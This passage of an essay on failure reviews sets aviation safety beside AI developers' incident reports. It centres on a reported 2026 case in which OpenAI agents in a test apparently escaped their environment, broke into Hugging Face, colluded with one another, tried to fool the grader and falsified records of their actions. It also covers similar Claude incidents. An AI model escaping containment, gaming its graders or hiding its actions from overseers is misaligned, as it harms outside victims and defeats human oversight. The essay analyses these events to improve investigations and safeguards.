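Aviation offers the strongest case that reviews can prevent repeat failures. Barnett and Reig Torra (2024), in *Airline safety: Still getting better?*, estimated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. The risk fell by a factor of about 39 while investigators were examining crashes and publishing their findings.

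Airlines and regulators have advantages at all four steps. Specialist investigators look for causes. A few manufacturers build most airliners, so one redesign can reach thousands of aircraft. Regulators can order the change and ground any aircraft without it. Airlines fly often enough, and record their flights in enough detail, to measure whether a problem has become rarer.

Ground-proximity warning systems are an example of a fix that reduced repeat failures. In December 1974 an airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain, killing 92 people. The US regulator, the FAA, then required large airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Crashes of this kind became much rarer. The equipment still depends on pilots responding, but it warns them at the moment of danger, whereas classroom training happens months earlier.

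Flying also became safer over the same decades because jet engines became more reliable, weather forecasts and navigation improved, and pilots could rehearse emergencies in simulators. Accident reports contributed to some of these changes, but others would have happened anyway because they saved fuel or money. The fall in deaths therefore cannot measure the effect of reviews alone.

The National Transportation Safety Board also investigates crashes of small private aircraft in the United States, and the FAA regulates these aircraft, yet private flying has roughly one fatal accident per 100,000 flight hours, many times the airlines' rate. Private pilots have less training and fly older and simpler aircraft, and no company monitors them. Good investigators are evidently not enough if the people they advise are numerous, short of money and hard to supervise.

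Airline safety can also fail at the second step. In October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, killing 189 people, after an automatic system repeatedly pushed its nose down in response to a faulty sensor. Within days, Boeing and the FAA told pilots how to recognise and counter the problem. Boeing began work on a software change, but airlines kept flying the aircraft. In March 2019 the same system contributed to a crash in Ethiopia that killed 157 people. Regulators then grounded the 737 MAX, and Boeing changed the system so that it compared two sensors and could not keep overriding the pilot. Investigators had identified the system's role early enough to prevent the second crash, but the interim instructions relied on pilots to respond correctly under extreme pressure.

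### Local repairs and policy changes

A simple model shows when a higher-level remedy is worth the extra difficulty. Suppose an organisation has twenty separate ways to fail, each with a 5 per cent chance of causing a failure in any year. After one failure, its managers can fix the one that caused it or change a policy that affects all twenty.

| Action | Calculation | Expected failures a year |
|---|---|---|
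| Nothing | 20 × 5% | 1.00 |
| Close the path that failed | 19 × 5% | 0.95 |
| Cut the risk on every path by 30% | 20 × 3.5% | 0.70 |
| Do both | 19 × 3.5% | 0.665 |

The local repair prevents 0.05 failures a year. The policy change would prevent 0.30, but only if the reviewers were right that the policy was a cause and managers carry out the change. If the chance of both is *p*, the policy change prevents an expected 0.30 × *p* failures a year, which exceeds 0.05 only if *p* is more than one in six.

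An organisation that made only local repairs could also reach 0.70 by closing six paths, but it would have to suffer six failures to find them, which would take about seven years on average.

These figures depend on five assumptions: the local repair always works, the two remedies cost the same, a mistaken policy change does no harm, the policy affects every path, and all the paths are equally dangerous. The 30 per cent reduction is invented, and a smaller effect would raise the threshold. A policy that was certain to succeed but cut each risk by only 5 per cent would do no better than the local repair.

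The assumption that the paths are equally dangerous is especially doubtful. Suppose one path has a 24 per cent chance of failing each year and the other nineteen have a 4 per cent chance each, so the expected total is still one failure a year. If the dangerous path has just failed, closing it prevents 0.24 failures a year, and the policy change would need an 80 per cent chance of success to be the better choice. If one of the other paths has failed, the policy change needs only about a 13 per cent chance. Managers therefore need records of near misses, because a single accident doesn't show how often a path has nearly failed before.

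Managers can often make a local repair and change the policy too, and they should usually make a cheap repair while they debate the policy. The choice between the two matters when money or attention is short, or when everyone believes the repair has solved the problem.

### The missing comparison

The model also shows why evidence is so scarce. A study might compare organisations averaging one failure a year with others that have reduced theirs to 0.70. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, it would need about 150 years of records in each group, such as fifteen organisations followed for ten years. Studies of rarer disasters would need far more.

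No known study has grouped reviews by the level of cause they identified and compared how often similar failures recurred. In 2017, Kellogg and colleagues noted that nobody had run a trial of RCA or of the remedies it produces. Nine years later, Challinor and colleagues found little robust evidence that systems-based investigations led to better remedies, which is only the second of the four steps. The claim that deeper reviews prevent more repeat failures therefore rests on reasoning and individual cases.

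Haunschild and Sullivan came closest to testing it in *Learning from Complexity* (2002), a study of American airlines from 1983 to 1997. They found that airlines whose earlier accidents and incidents had more varied causes later had fewer accidents. They suggested that varied causes make people search more deeply, while similar ones encourage them to settle for a familiar explanation such as pilot error. This fits the case for deeper reviews, but the study measured the variety of causes, not their level, and the researchers could not observe the airlines' reviews.

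England could have learned more from PSIRF by choosing at random which trusts adopted it first and comparing their rates of repeat incidents with those of trusts still waiting. Staff who no longer fear blame may report more incidents, which could make a successful reform look like a rise in harm. Researchers would therefore have needed to count outcomes that staff cannot easily overlook, such as operations on the wrong part of the body.

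## What causes AI developers name in their own reviews

AI companies mostly review their own failures, and they publish some of the results on their websites. Two reviews from 2025 differ sharply in depth. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, criticised its own decision to release a product, while Anthropic found three faults in the computer systems that run its Claude models.

### A flattering chatbot and three bugs

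On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update that made ChatGPT sycophantic. The chatbot flattered people, confirmed their doubts and encouraged them to act on impulse. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. Its review, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), blamed a combination of changes that had each looked beneficial. One was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer a chatbot that agrees with them.

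OpenAI also asked why it had released the update. The results of its standard tests were good, and the small group of users who tried the new version liked it. Some expert testers said that the chatbot's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the launch process included no test for sycophancy. OpenAI relied on the good results despite the testers' doubts, and later described this as "the wrong call".

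That decision followed from OpenAI's standing policy on what could block a launch. Its safety checks could do so mainly if a malicious user might do direct harm with the model. It used tests for problems such as deception more to track progress than to stop a release. This policy was a choice about accepted risk, which makes it a level 4 cause. OpenAI changed it by promising to block future launches over bad behaviour even when the evidence was only qualitative. OpenAI did not discuss whether to stop training models on users' approval.

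Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) names causes closer to the tactical end of the scale. It describes three bugs that made Claude's answers worse in August and early September 2025. The first sent some requests to the wrong servers. It affected 0.8 per cent of requests to one model until a routine change in traffic raised the share to 16 per cent in the worst hour. The second occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third was a fault in another piece of software. An earlier workaround had hidden this fault until engineers removed the workaround, believing they had solved the underlying problem.

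Anthropic admitted that its tests were too noisy to reveal the damage, and that its privacy rules made it harder for engineers to examine the conversations that went wrong. It promised more sensitive tests, continuous checks on live systems and better debugging tools. All of these causes and remedies are at levels 1 to 3.

One level 4 choice, running Claude on three kinds of hardware, appears in the review only as background. This gives Anthropic more capacity, but engineers must check every change on all three. The bugs produced different symptoms on different platforms, which delayed the diagnosis. Anthropic could have listed the choice as a contributing cause, but nothing in its account suggests that relying on one kind of hardware would have been wiser. As with the London blackout, a mostly tactical finding seems about right.

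### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. The models ran as AI agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks over many steps, and OpenAI had switched off some of their usual safeguards. Agents left the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They also gained control of part of OpenAI's research network. Most of the activity came from an unreleased research model, and the rest from GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, two outside groups OpenAI had asked to investigate, found that about 700 agents joined the attack and coordinated through an improvised message board. The main intrusion lasted from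 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI's monitoring did not reveal it. Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer concerned about its own data. On 20 July OpenAI's staff found evidence that the intruders were OpenAI's agents.

### What OpenAI added in August

OpenAI (2026) published its first account on 21 July. It said the models were "hyperfocused" on solving the test and had used a previously unknown software flaw to get out of a "highly isolated environment". OpenAI concluded that security and safety must keep pace with what models can do, and it promised stronger containment and monitoring. Apart from that general lesson, its explanation stayed at levels 1 and 2. A shallow account was understandable, because OpenAI had learned only a day earlier that its agents were involved.

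On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report and a companion post, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). By then, its investigators had reviewed the training of the models involved and found that agents had behaved similarly during training and been rewarded for it.

OpenAI trains these models partly by reinforcement learning. A model attempts a task, an automatic grader scores the result, and training makes the behaviour behind high scores more common. Reward hacking means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that was supposed to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. The agent obtained the original, copied it and received a positive reward.

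Cases like this became more frequent as training went on. In one training run that contributed to the research model, agents increasingly probed out-of-bounds parts of their environment. The overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents hardly changed, but more serious ones, such as those passing data, became much more common.

Agents went out of bounds most often when the tools they were meant to use were missing or broken. Suppose agents make 1,000 attempts at tasks that nobody could complete with the tools provided. In 990 attempts they stay within bounds and fail. In the other ten they go out of bounds, and four of these produce an answer that the grader accepts. Training then rewards only out-of-bounds behaviour, so a few broken tasks can teach a bad habit even if almost every agent behaves well at first. OpenAI says that it tries to repair such tasks but has difficulty catching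 them all because of the scale of its training.

The July test had a similar flaw. It used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, and its developers had said that some might be impossible. OpenAI found 198 tasks that none of its models had ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on their message board. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

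That ratio may overstate the effect of impossible tasks. An agent that has solved its task has no reason to ask for help, so we would expect most tasks on the board to be unsolved even if the agents had done nothing wrong. Some of the 198 may also be very hard rather than impossible. However, OpenAI also found that agents allowed to work for longer were more likely to probe their environment and join the message board. Together, these findings support one of OpenAI's remedies, rewarding agents for stopping safely when they cannot complete a task.

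The companion post gives a more complicated motive than the one given in July. OpenAI reports that most agents had already obtained answers by cheating, but reasoned that the grader would also check how they got them. Many kept attacking Hugging Face for this reason. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check this, so the break-in could not have improved their scores.

### The findings and the plan by level

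OpenAI's plan of action consists of more secure research systems, closer monitoring, better training and a stronger incident response. The table lists the main causes in OpenAI's August report and post alongside the remedies meant to address them.

| Level | Causes | Remedies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | Agents cheated and adopted one another's goals, supporting software had unknown flaws, and staff who saw early signs let tests continue | Several independent layers of isolation, and regular automated security tests |
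| 3 | Training rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour, some test tasks may have been impossible, and staff escalated early signs poorly | Graders that reward safe stopping, and clearer rules on who must respond and who can stop a test |
| 4 | Internal tests had weaker safeguards than public products | Compulsory monitoring whenever the most capable models use tools in training or tests |
| 5 | None | None |

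The training faults belong at level 3 because a research manager can repair tasks and graders without changing what OpenAI is trying to build. The level 4 entry is borderline. Before July, OpenAI monitored the reasoning of many models in training and most of its internal coding agents, but not the tests in this incident, and it does not say why. The omission would be a gap in procedure if a research team had simply left the tests out, but a standing decision about accepted risk if senior managers had decided that internal tests needed less protection than products.

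Some of these remedies rank as strong, such as using several independent barriers to keep a test off the internet. Monitoring depends more on people, but OpenAI has tried to reduce that dependence by requiring responders to pause the activity after the most severe alerts unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. This puts the burden of proof on those who want to continue, which NASA failed to do before the Challenger launch.

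OpenAI also estimates that its present monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But the company says it used hindsight from its investigation to make its monitors better at recognising the kinds of behaviour in this incident. They should therefore do well on it, which makes the estimate weaker evidence than it seems of how they would do on another. OpenAI accepts that future incidents may look different.

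### Aims that the review took as given

OpenAI trained the research model to be "highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to a passage of the technical report quoted in CyberScoop's *OpenAI*. Training also aimed to make the model better at working with other agents. Both abilities helped turn a failed test into an attack by hundreds of agents. OpenAI calls persistence valuable and crucial for complex tasks, and proposes to teach models when to stop.

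This remedy is single-loop learning, but it may still be the right answer. A model that works for days on a solvable problem and gives up on a broken one would be more useful and less dangerous than a model that never gives up or one that gives up too soon. OpenAI does not compare this remedy with developing persistence more slowly until it can test such models safely, so readers can't tell whether its leaders rejected that option or never raised it.

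The case for testing with reduced safeguards is stronger, because a developer needs to know what a model could do if criminals got around its protections. A test with every safeguard on would mostly measure the safeguards. OpenAI gives this reason for testing with reduced safeguards and continues to do so.

However, "reduced safeguards" covers several things that a reviewer could separate. Filters that block dangerous cyber work have to be off in a test of cyber skill. Monitoring can stay on because it lets staff watch the work without preventing it, and OpenAI now requires it. A third safeguard is instructions to stay within bounds. After the incident, OpenAI reran the test with the instructions and surrounding software from its public products, and found that agents' tendency to attack systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold. Such instructions should be part of every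 test if they leave a model's measured skill unchanged, but OpenAI does not report whether they do.

Forlini points out that OpenAI did not publish the instructions it gave the agents in July, and did not respond when she asked about them. Without those instructions, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the agents ignored a clear limit or never received one.

OpenAI comes closest to discussing a strategic choice when it explains its earlier network controls, which it says balanced security and utility based on its understanding of the threat at the time. A deeper review would establish who chose that balance, what they knew about the models then in training, and how much slower research would have been under stricter controls.

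### What OpenAI deferred

OpenAI says the technical report "focuses on the technical lessons learned", while a separate review of how staff respond to such incidents continues. As a result, the August account identifies which alarms sounded but explains very little about why people let the tests go on, even though staff had seen signs of trouble weeks before the break-in.

The two documents OpenAI published that day differ on how much this mattered. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that early signals "could have" triggered an earlier response, but in the companion post it wrote that they "should have", and that weaknesses in its response and escalation contributed to the incident.

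Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, criticised the report on similar grounds in *OpenAI Offers Straight-Laced Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). He found some good practical measures in the plan but little deep reflection, and thought OpenAI had mistaken a profound problem for a mostly prosaic one. He also complained that the report contained almost none of the models' reasoning and none of OpenAI employees' reasoning.

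His complaint about employees applies to both the technical report and the companion post, but his complaint about the models applies only to the report, because the post quotes the models at length. An analyst using CAST would want to know what the staff on duty believed, whether they had authority to stop a test, and what consequences they would have faced for stopping it. OpenAI partly answers the first question for one group, saying that the leaders who handled an outage in early July did not appreciate the significance of the message board. OpenAI also began changing its escalation rules before it finished finding out why escalation had failed. That is sensible as a stopgap, but the continuing review might show that people had the authority to stop a test and were reluctant to use it.

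### What employees say they told their managers

The New York Times has since reported a possible level 4 cause that OpenAI's account does not mention. In the article, which DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, two employees say they emailed top executives months before the incident because they were worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that OpenAI could release the models on time. According to the employees, nobody added any safeguards.

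Reuters followed in November with a longer history, which NDTV republished as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*. Five people familiar with the matter said that staff had raised security concerns with leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some came to believe that managers cared more about keeping up with competitors than about security. Three said that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the environments where researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools, and the changes were not always checked.

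The emails are more relevant to the July incident than the Reuters report is. They concern the safeguard that failed and record a reason for not strengthening it, which meets one of the requirements for treating a remote factor as a cause. Most of the warnings in the Reuters report were about spies and rivals who might steal OpenAI's technology, and only the claim about test environments relates directly to agents getting out of one.

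The link between release dates and the break-in is weaker. The research model that did most of the damage was never meant for release, so a deadline cannot directly explain haste in testing it. A deadline could explain why the company's tests in general, including those of GPT-5.6 Sol, lacked monitoring. Hindsight may also make these emails look more exceptional than they were. Most of the sources are anonymous, and the New York Times is suing OpenAI over copyright, which it discloses in its article.

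OpenAI disputes the overall account. Its spokesman told the Times that the company takes security concerns seriously, though it recognises "a need to move faster". It told Reuters that it invests heavily in security and now reviews its internal tools regularly. In the replies as reported, OpenAI did not say whether executives put release dates ahead of monitoring.

### Anthropic's explanations

Nine days after OpenAI admitted responsibility, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were running without cyber safeguards, as OpenAI's had been. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the models' internet access to a misconfiguration in a test environment that another company provided. Taken alone, this explanation is at level 1 or 2 and places the error with a contractor.

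A fourth incident shows why that explanation was incomplete. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the Institute's tests. The Institute had deliberately given the model internet access, so misconfiguration could not have been the cause. A correct configuration would probably have prevented the first three incidents, but it would not have changed how the model behaves when it can reach real systems.

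In a later assessment, Anthropic moved up the scale to level 3 causes and remedies, which closely resemble OpenAI's. It conceded that its pre-release checks had given no warning of such serious misbehaviour, and said it had renewed its efforts to repair or remove training environments that encourage it. It also added a test in which the task is misconfigured and has no permitted solution. The diagnosis is more credible because two competitors found the same kind of training fault, though Anthropic had OpenAI's published findings to guide it.

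Late detection is another cause that the word "misconfiguration" does not cover. According to a letter from the office of US Rep. Casar, which draws on Anthropic's answers to an earlier enquiry, the first incident happened in April 2026 and went unnoticed for about three months. Anthropic began checking its test records on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's announcement. Casar argues that nothing in Anthropic's answers suggests its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. The timing supports that criticism. It also shows that publishing even a preliminary review can lead another company to look for the same failure.

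Anthropic disclosed a different gap in August, in a periodic report on the risks of its models. Since May 2025 it had deployed models with filters meant to stop them from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that for eleven months the filters did not cover conversations with contractors. As in the July tests, a safeguard that protected the public product was missing from other work, though the danger was different.

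Anthropic tightened its rules for outside testers, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. It also announced better monitoring, stronger test environments and stricter controls on training, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* (2026). The rules for testers correct a weakness in Anthropic's own supervision, which an explanation that considered only the contractor would have missed.

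Meta and Google have made similar disclosures. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that Meta's models had hacked real systems during tests before release, and DT Next also names Google. If a company traces such an incident to a contractor's error, its reviewers still have to ask who at the company chose the contractor, approved the test and decided how closely to watch it.

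### Decisions that went further than the reviews

The companies' actions were more strategic than the causes they named. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for deployment, moved staff to security and safety work, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It acknowledged "significant cost and delays to frontier research". NDTV reports that in August an executive reassigned a quarter of the engineers who run OpenAI's products to improving its security.

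OpenAI went further in September. After new safeguards failed to keep another model off the internet, it paused training of its most advanced models, then said it would not release the newest, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to DT Next, OpenAI researchers had raised the security concerns behind that decision. If the earlier account of the emails is right, executives had previously put release dates ahead of employees' warnings.

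Anthropic also stopped testing for a time, and when it resumed, it assigned 150 product engineers to work mainly on security. It wrote that alignment and security must mature faster than capabilities, and gave this as one reason for supporting a coordinated and verifiable approach to the pace of AI development. Such an arrangement between companies or governments would be a level 5 remedy. It implies a level 5 cause, since a company that slows down alone may lose ground to its competitors. In making this argument, Anthropic does not examine its own level 4 choice of how fast to go while no such arrangement exists.

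These decisions are strong evidence that AI developers sometimes make strategic changes as well as tactical repairs. Only top management can hold back a flagship product or stop a major training run, and both cost a company money and delay its work. OpenAI's leaders slowed down even though they published no finding that speed had been a cause.

A pause is a weaker correction than a new standing policy. OpenAI described its August pause as time to improve security and gather evidence before going ahead, so the pause delayed the training run without changing the goal. The monitoring rule is more durable because it applies to every future run above a stated level of capability. OpenAI also committed to "pacing capabilities when needed" so that its safeguards stay ahead. That commitment could become a level 4 change, but only if the company says what evidence would require it to slow down and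 who decides.

These decisions also had reasons other than the incident. OpenAI linked its stronger safeguards partly to the expected abilities of its next model, Astra, and officials were pressuring the company at the time. We cannot tell how much of the change came from the review.

### What a company leaves out of a published report

The published report is only part of OpenAI's review. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, and a board-level safety committee have also examined the investigation and the remedies. Either group may have discussed release dates, competition or the value of persistent agents, and the public documents would not necessarily show it.

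Lawyers had a large part in the response. OpenAI says it worked with outside counsel and with experts hired to assist them, including the security firm CrowdStrike. Companies often hire experts through lawyers because this can help keep the experts' work confidential in court. OpenAI had good reason to expect legal trouble. Fifteen state attorneys general had written to ask for more details, CyberScoop reports, and Alabama's issued a subpoena two days before the report came out. Others had asked the company to preserve internal documents, according to Axios.

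Companies may also withhold information for security, since a precise account of an attack might help somebody repeat it. But security cannot explain the strategic omissions, because a hacker would learn nothing useful from a statement that OpenAI had valued speed over monitoring. Forlini observes that Hugging Face, the victim, published more technical detail than OpenAI did, including lines of code.

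Fear of liability fits the omissions better, since a strategic cause is riskier to admit than a software flaw. In May 2025, when no outside company had suffered a break-in, OpenAI wrote that it had overridden its testers and been wrong to do so. Its report on the far more serious 2026 incident contains no comparable statement about a decision by senior managers. The two events differ in many ways, and managers may have made no such decision in 2026. But an organisation under investigation by several states would have had a reason to leave such a statement out.

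## Outside investigators and legal duties for AI incidents

In its published account of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI does not name any decision by a senior manager as a cause. An outside investigator with enough access could look for one. But the first outsiders to examine the incident agreed to study only the agents' behaviour, not the company's conduct, and the laws that require AI developers to report incidents seldom require information about management either.

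### Six days at OpenAI

Three people carried out the investigation. Two came from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether AI systems could cause a catastrophe, and one from Redwood Research. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe their terms in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on 29 July and planned to spend two days on its premises. OpenAI invited them back twice after they pointed out gaps in the data, for a total of six days. They took no payment but used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models for their analysis.

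The agreement listed seven questions the investigators could ask: which models took part, what instructions the agents had, what the agents did and in what order, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had contributed. OpenAI requested the last question. It also set the period as 26 June to 13 July, but nearly all the evidence came from 7 July onwards.

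OpenAI gave the investigators about 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' message board. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers. They could not run the main model, which OpenAI had deactivated, or search the company's systems themselves.

The return visits improved the evidence considerably. On the first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. Those transcripts could not show how common the behaviour was, because they left out agents that did nothing wrong. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board. The investigators could then report that over 90 per cent of the 533 agents already active there quickly joined the attack.

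OpenAI could redact any non-public information. In return, if a redaction removed something important and the two sides could not agree on how to describe it, the investigators could tell readers so. They reported no such case, but they did mark one redaction about how OpenAI had trained and used the main model. OpenAI's own review had placed its most important level 3 cause in that same area.

### What the agents were trying to do

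In July, the usual explanation was that the agents broke into Hugging Face to steal the answers to their test. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* still gave that account. Wijk and colleagues found that most of the agents were trying to learn how the automatic grader worked so that they could fool it. OpenAI gave a similar explanation the same day, in a report that drew partly on their work, so readers cannot tell who found it first. The motive affects the remedy, because better protection for the answers would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

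The investigators added the most detail about how the agents cooperated. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the others. Recruiter agents looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to volunteer. Agents recognised that the attack was outside their assignment, but joined because they thought the research would be useful to the group and because they were generally inclined to help their peers.

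OpenAI's main explanation, that training had rewarded out-of-bounds behaviour, does not fully account for this. An agent rewarded for its own score has no obvious reason to sacrifice it. An OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions. That would be another level 3 cause, but the investigators could not pursue it because training was outside their remit.

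Many agents also wanted to hide how they had obtained their answers, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contained falsified records of an agent's actions. All the examples the investigators found were small, obvious trials. In a summary under the same title, Greenblatt (2026) wrote that agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans and were mostly trying to fool the grader. However, the agents showed little interest in raising the alarm. Platformer reports that a search of the transcripts found three to six cases in which an agent briefly considered telling a person about the hacking.

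The outside report also partly addresses Forlini's complaint that OpenAI had not published the agents' instructions. According to Wijk and colleagues, each agent was told to use one specified weakness in the target software and warned that any other approach would fail. The agents therefore ignored a clear limit on method, which is different from a limit on where they could go.

For many tasks, no agent could have obeyed that instruction and succeeded. The test's developers estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the targets, or roughly 270 to 360 of the 898 tasks, cannot be broken in the specified way. OpenAI counted only 198 tasks that its models had never solved. Both figures could be right if models sometimes passed an impossible task in a way the grader should have rejected.

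### The investigators' own limits

Nobody could have read all the evidence in the time available. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, the fragments of words that a model processes. If each had three million tokens, or about 2.25 million words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 150 hours to read one transcript and about a century of full-time work to read them all.

The investigators therefore had AI agents do most of the reading. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. The investigators warn that these agents made mistakes, such as leaving a large amount of data out of a draft chart. The agents also tended to take the viewpoint of whichever agent they were reading about, and described one plainly malicious act in a way that hid the malice. The investigators saw no sign that the model had lied to them but could not rule it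 out.

The three investigators also disclosed a pressure on their own judgement. METR needs companies to keep inviting it in, and the investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage other developers from doing so. They write that this influenced decisions they made while drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, although they stand by their conclusions. Refusing payment gave them one less reason to please OpenAI, but it did not remove this pressure.

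Critics thought the terms were too narrow. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) cited the six days and the reliance on AI agents, and called the result "not exactly a complete study". The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI. According to Common Dreams, two experts, Arnold and Llerena, said that as far as they knew, everyone who had examined the incident had done so with OpenAI's consent.

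The exclusions support the critics. The investigators could not assess OpenAI's safeguards, the full extent of the break-in, the company's own investigation or its planned remedies. They also could not ask whether the incident was part of a wider pattern, although OpenAI had said that agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May. Most of the agents' intrusion into OpenAI's own network was also excluded, because it continued after 13 July. No outsider examined why staff let the tests continue or who had allowed them to run without monitoring.

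A short, narrow inquiry still had advantages. Within seven weeks of the attack, the public received a detailed account from people who had read the agents' reasoning and who published their doubts about it. Aviation investigators also issue early factual reports, but they follow them with a full analysis. METR and Redwood had no agreement with OpenAI for a second stage covering the company's decisions.

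### What METR wanted to ask

METR had proposed much deeper investigations on 28 July, the day before it signed the agreement. According to The Decoder, METR wanted companies to log incidents in which agents act against their developers' intentions and to investigate the worst ones thoroughly, with independent researchers leading or closely reviewing the work. In May, METR had documented 44 such incidents across the main developers.

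METR's questions cover what happened and why. Investigators would ask which models took part, which safeguards were active, how the agents reasoned, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in other circumstances. They would also try to trace the behaviour to particular training runs, find out whether it had appeared suddenly, and judge whether the company's remedies would remove the cause.

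To answer these questions, researchers would have to run the models themselves and try to reproduce the behaviour. They would also need complete transcripts, interviews with staff and a way to search the training data for similar incidents. Ideally they would retrain a model without part of its data to see whether the behaviour disappeared, a comparison that most reviews of remote causes lack. METR accepted that a full investigation could take weeks or months.

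The proposal would reach level 3, because training and safeguards are matters of procedure and resources. It does not cover who approved a test, what warnings they had received or what they gave up by waiting. It uses "root cause" to mean the origin of a model's behaviour. This definition suits METR, whose expertise is in testing models, but it is another case of investigators looking for the causes they know best. The interviews could uncover a level 4 cause only if the investigators asked about decisions as well as models.

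### Longer access at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic later commissioned METR to investigate its own incidents. SecurityWeek reports that METR received wide access to transcripts and staff for an initial eight weeks. That is much longer than six days, and access to staff gives METR a better chance of learning why nobody noticed the first incident for about three months.

No findings seem to have been published by late November 2026. METR's list of publications on 23 November had no report on the Anthropic incidents, though the list is incomplete and also omits the August report on Hugging Face. METR did publish an 11-week study of how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, for which it interviewed employees and learned about unreleased models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes this study as separate from the incident investigation.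 It is encouraging that Anthropic will evidently let outsiders publish sensitive facts about how it works, but the study does not show what Anthropic would let them publish about a failure.

In September OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access". On 16 November the company announced agreements with four organisations to embed their staff at OpenAI as assessors. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* quotes the terms at length.

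| Assessor | Task | A limit on the work |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months testing whether models could secretly work against OpenAI, and whether OpenAI would notice | OpenAI approves the employees they may speak to |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | Spend six weeks judging the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside OpenAI |
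| Goodfire | Examine the internal workings of models during training | Its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Unlike a post-incident review, these assessors could catch a problem before it causes an incident. METR and Redwood staff had also spent three weeks testing OpenAI's internal monitoring and found new weaknesses, according to METR's list, so outsiders have now examined at least one safeguard that the July agreement excluded. But Mowshowitz points out that none of the four will check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. They may find a weak safeguard without being asked to identify who accepted the weakness.

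The rules on interviews make strategic causes particularly hard to find. Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. For example, two employees told The New York Times that executives had put a release date ahead of monitoring. If an employee told Apollo the same thing, the best evidence would be emails that OpenAI holds.

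Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that the industry had no standards for embedded assessment, that assessors could ask to speak to other employees, and that the company expected to deepen the arrangements. Some restrictions are reasonable, since the assessors will see valuable secrets. METR itself disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys and probed its systems, although it believed they had reached nothing sensitive.

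OpenAI's firing of three safety researchers may make employees less willing to talk to outside investigators, whatever the reason for it. One of the three, Tomek Korbak, was OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. In Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak says he was told he was fired for how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI says that the three broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that the dismissals had nothing to do with safety concerns or speaking out.

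### What the law requires a review to explain

A legal duty could make a company disclose facts it would prefer to withhold. But most of the new AI laws require companies to notify the authorities of an incident, and few require a review that explains why it happened.

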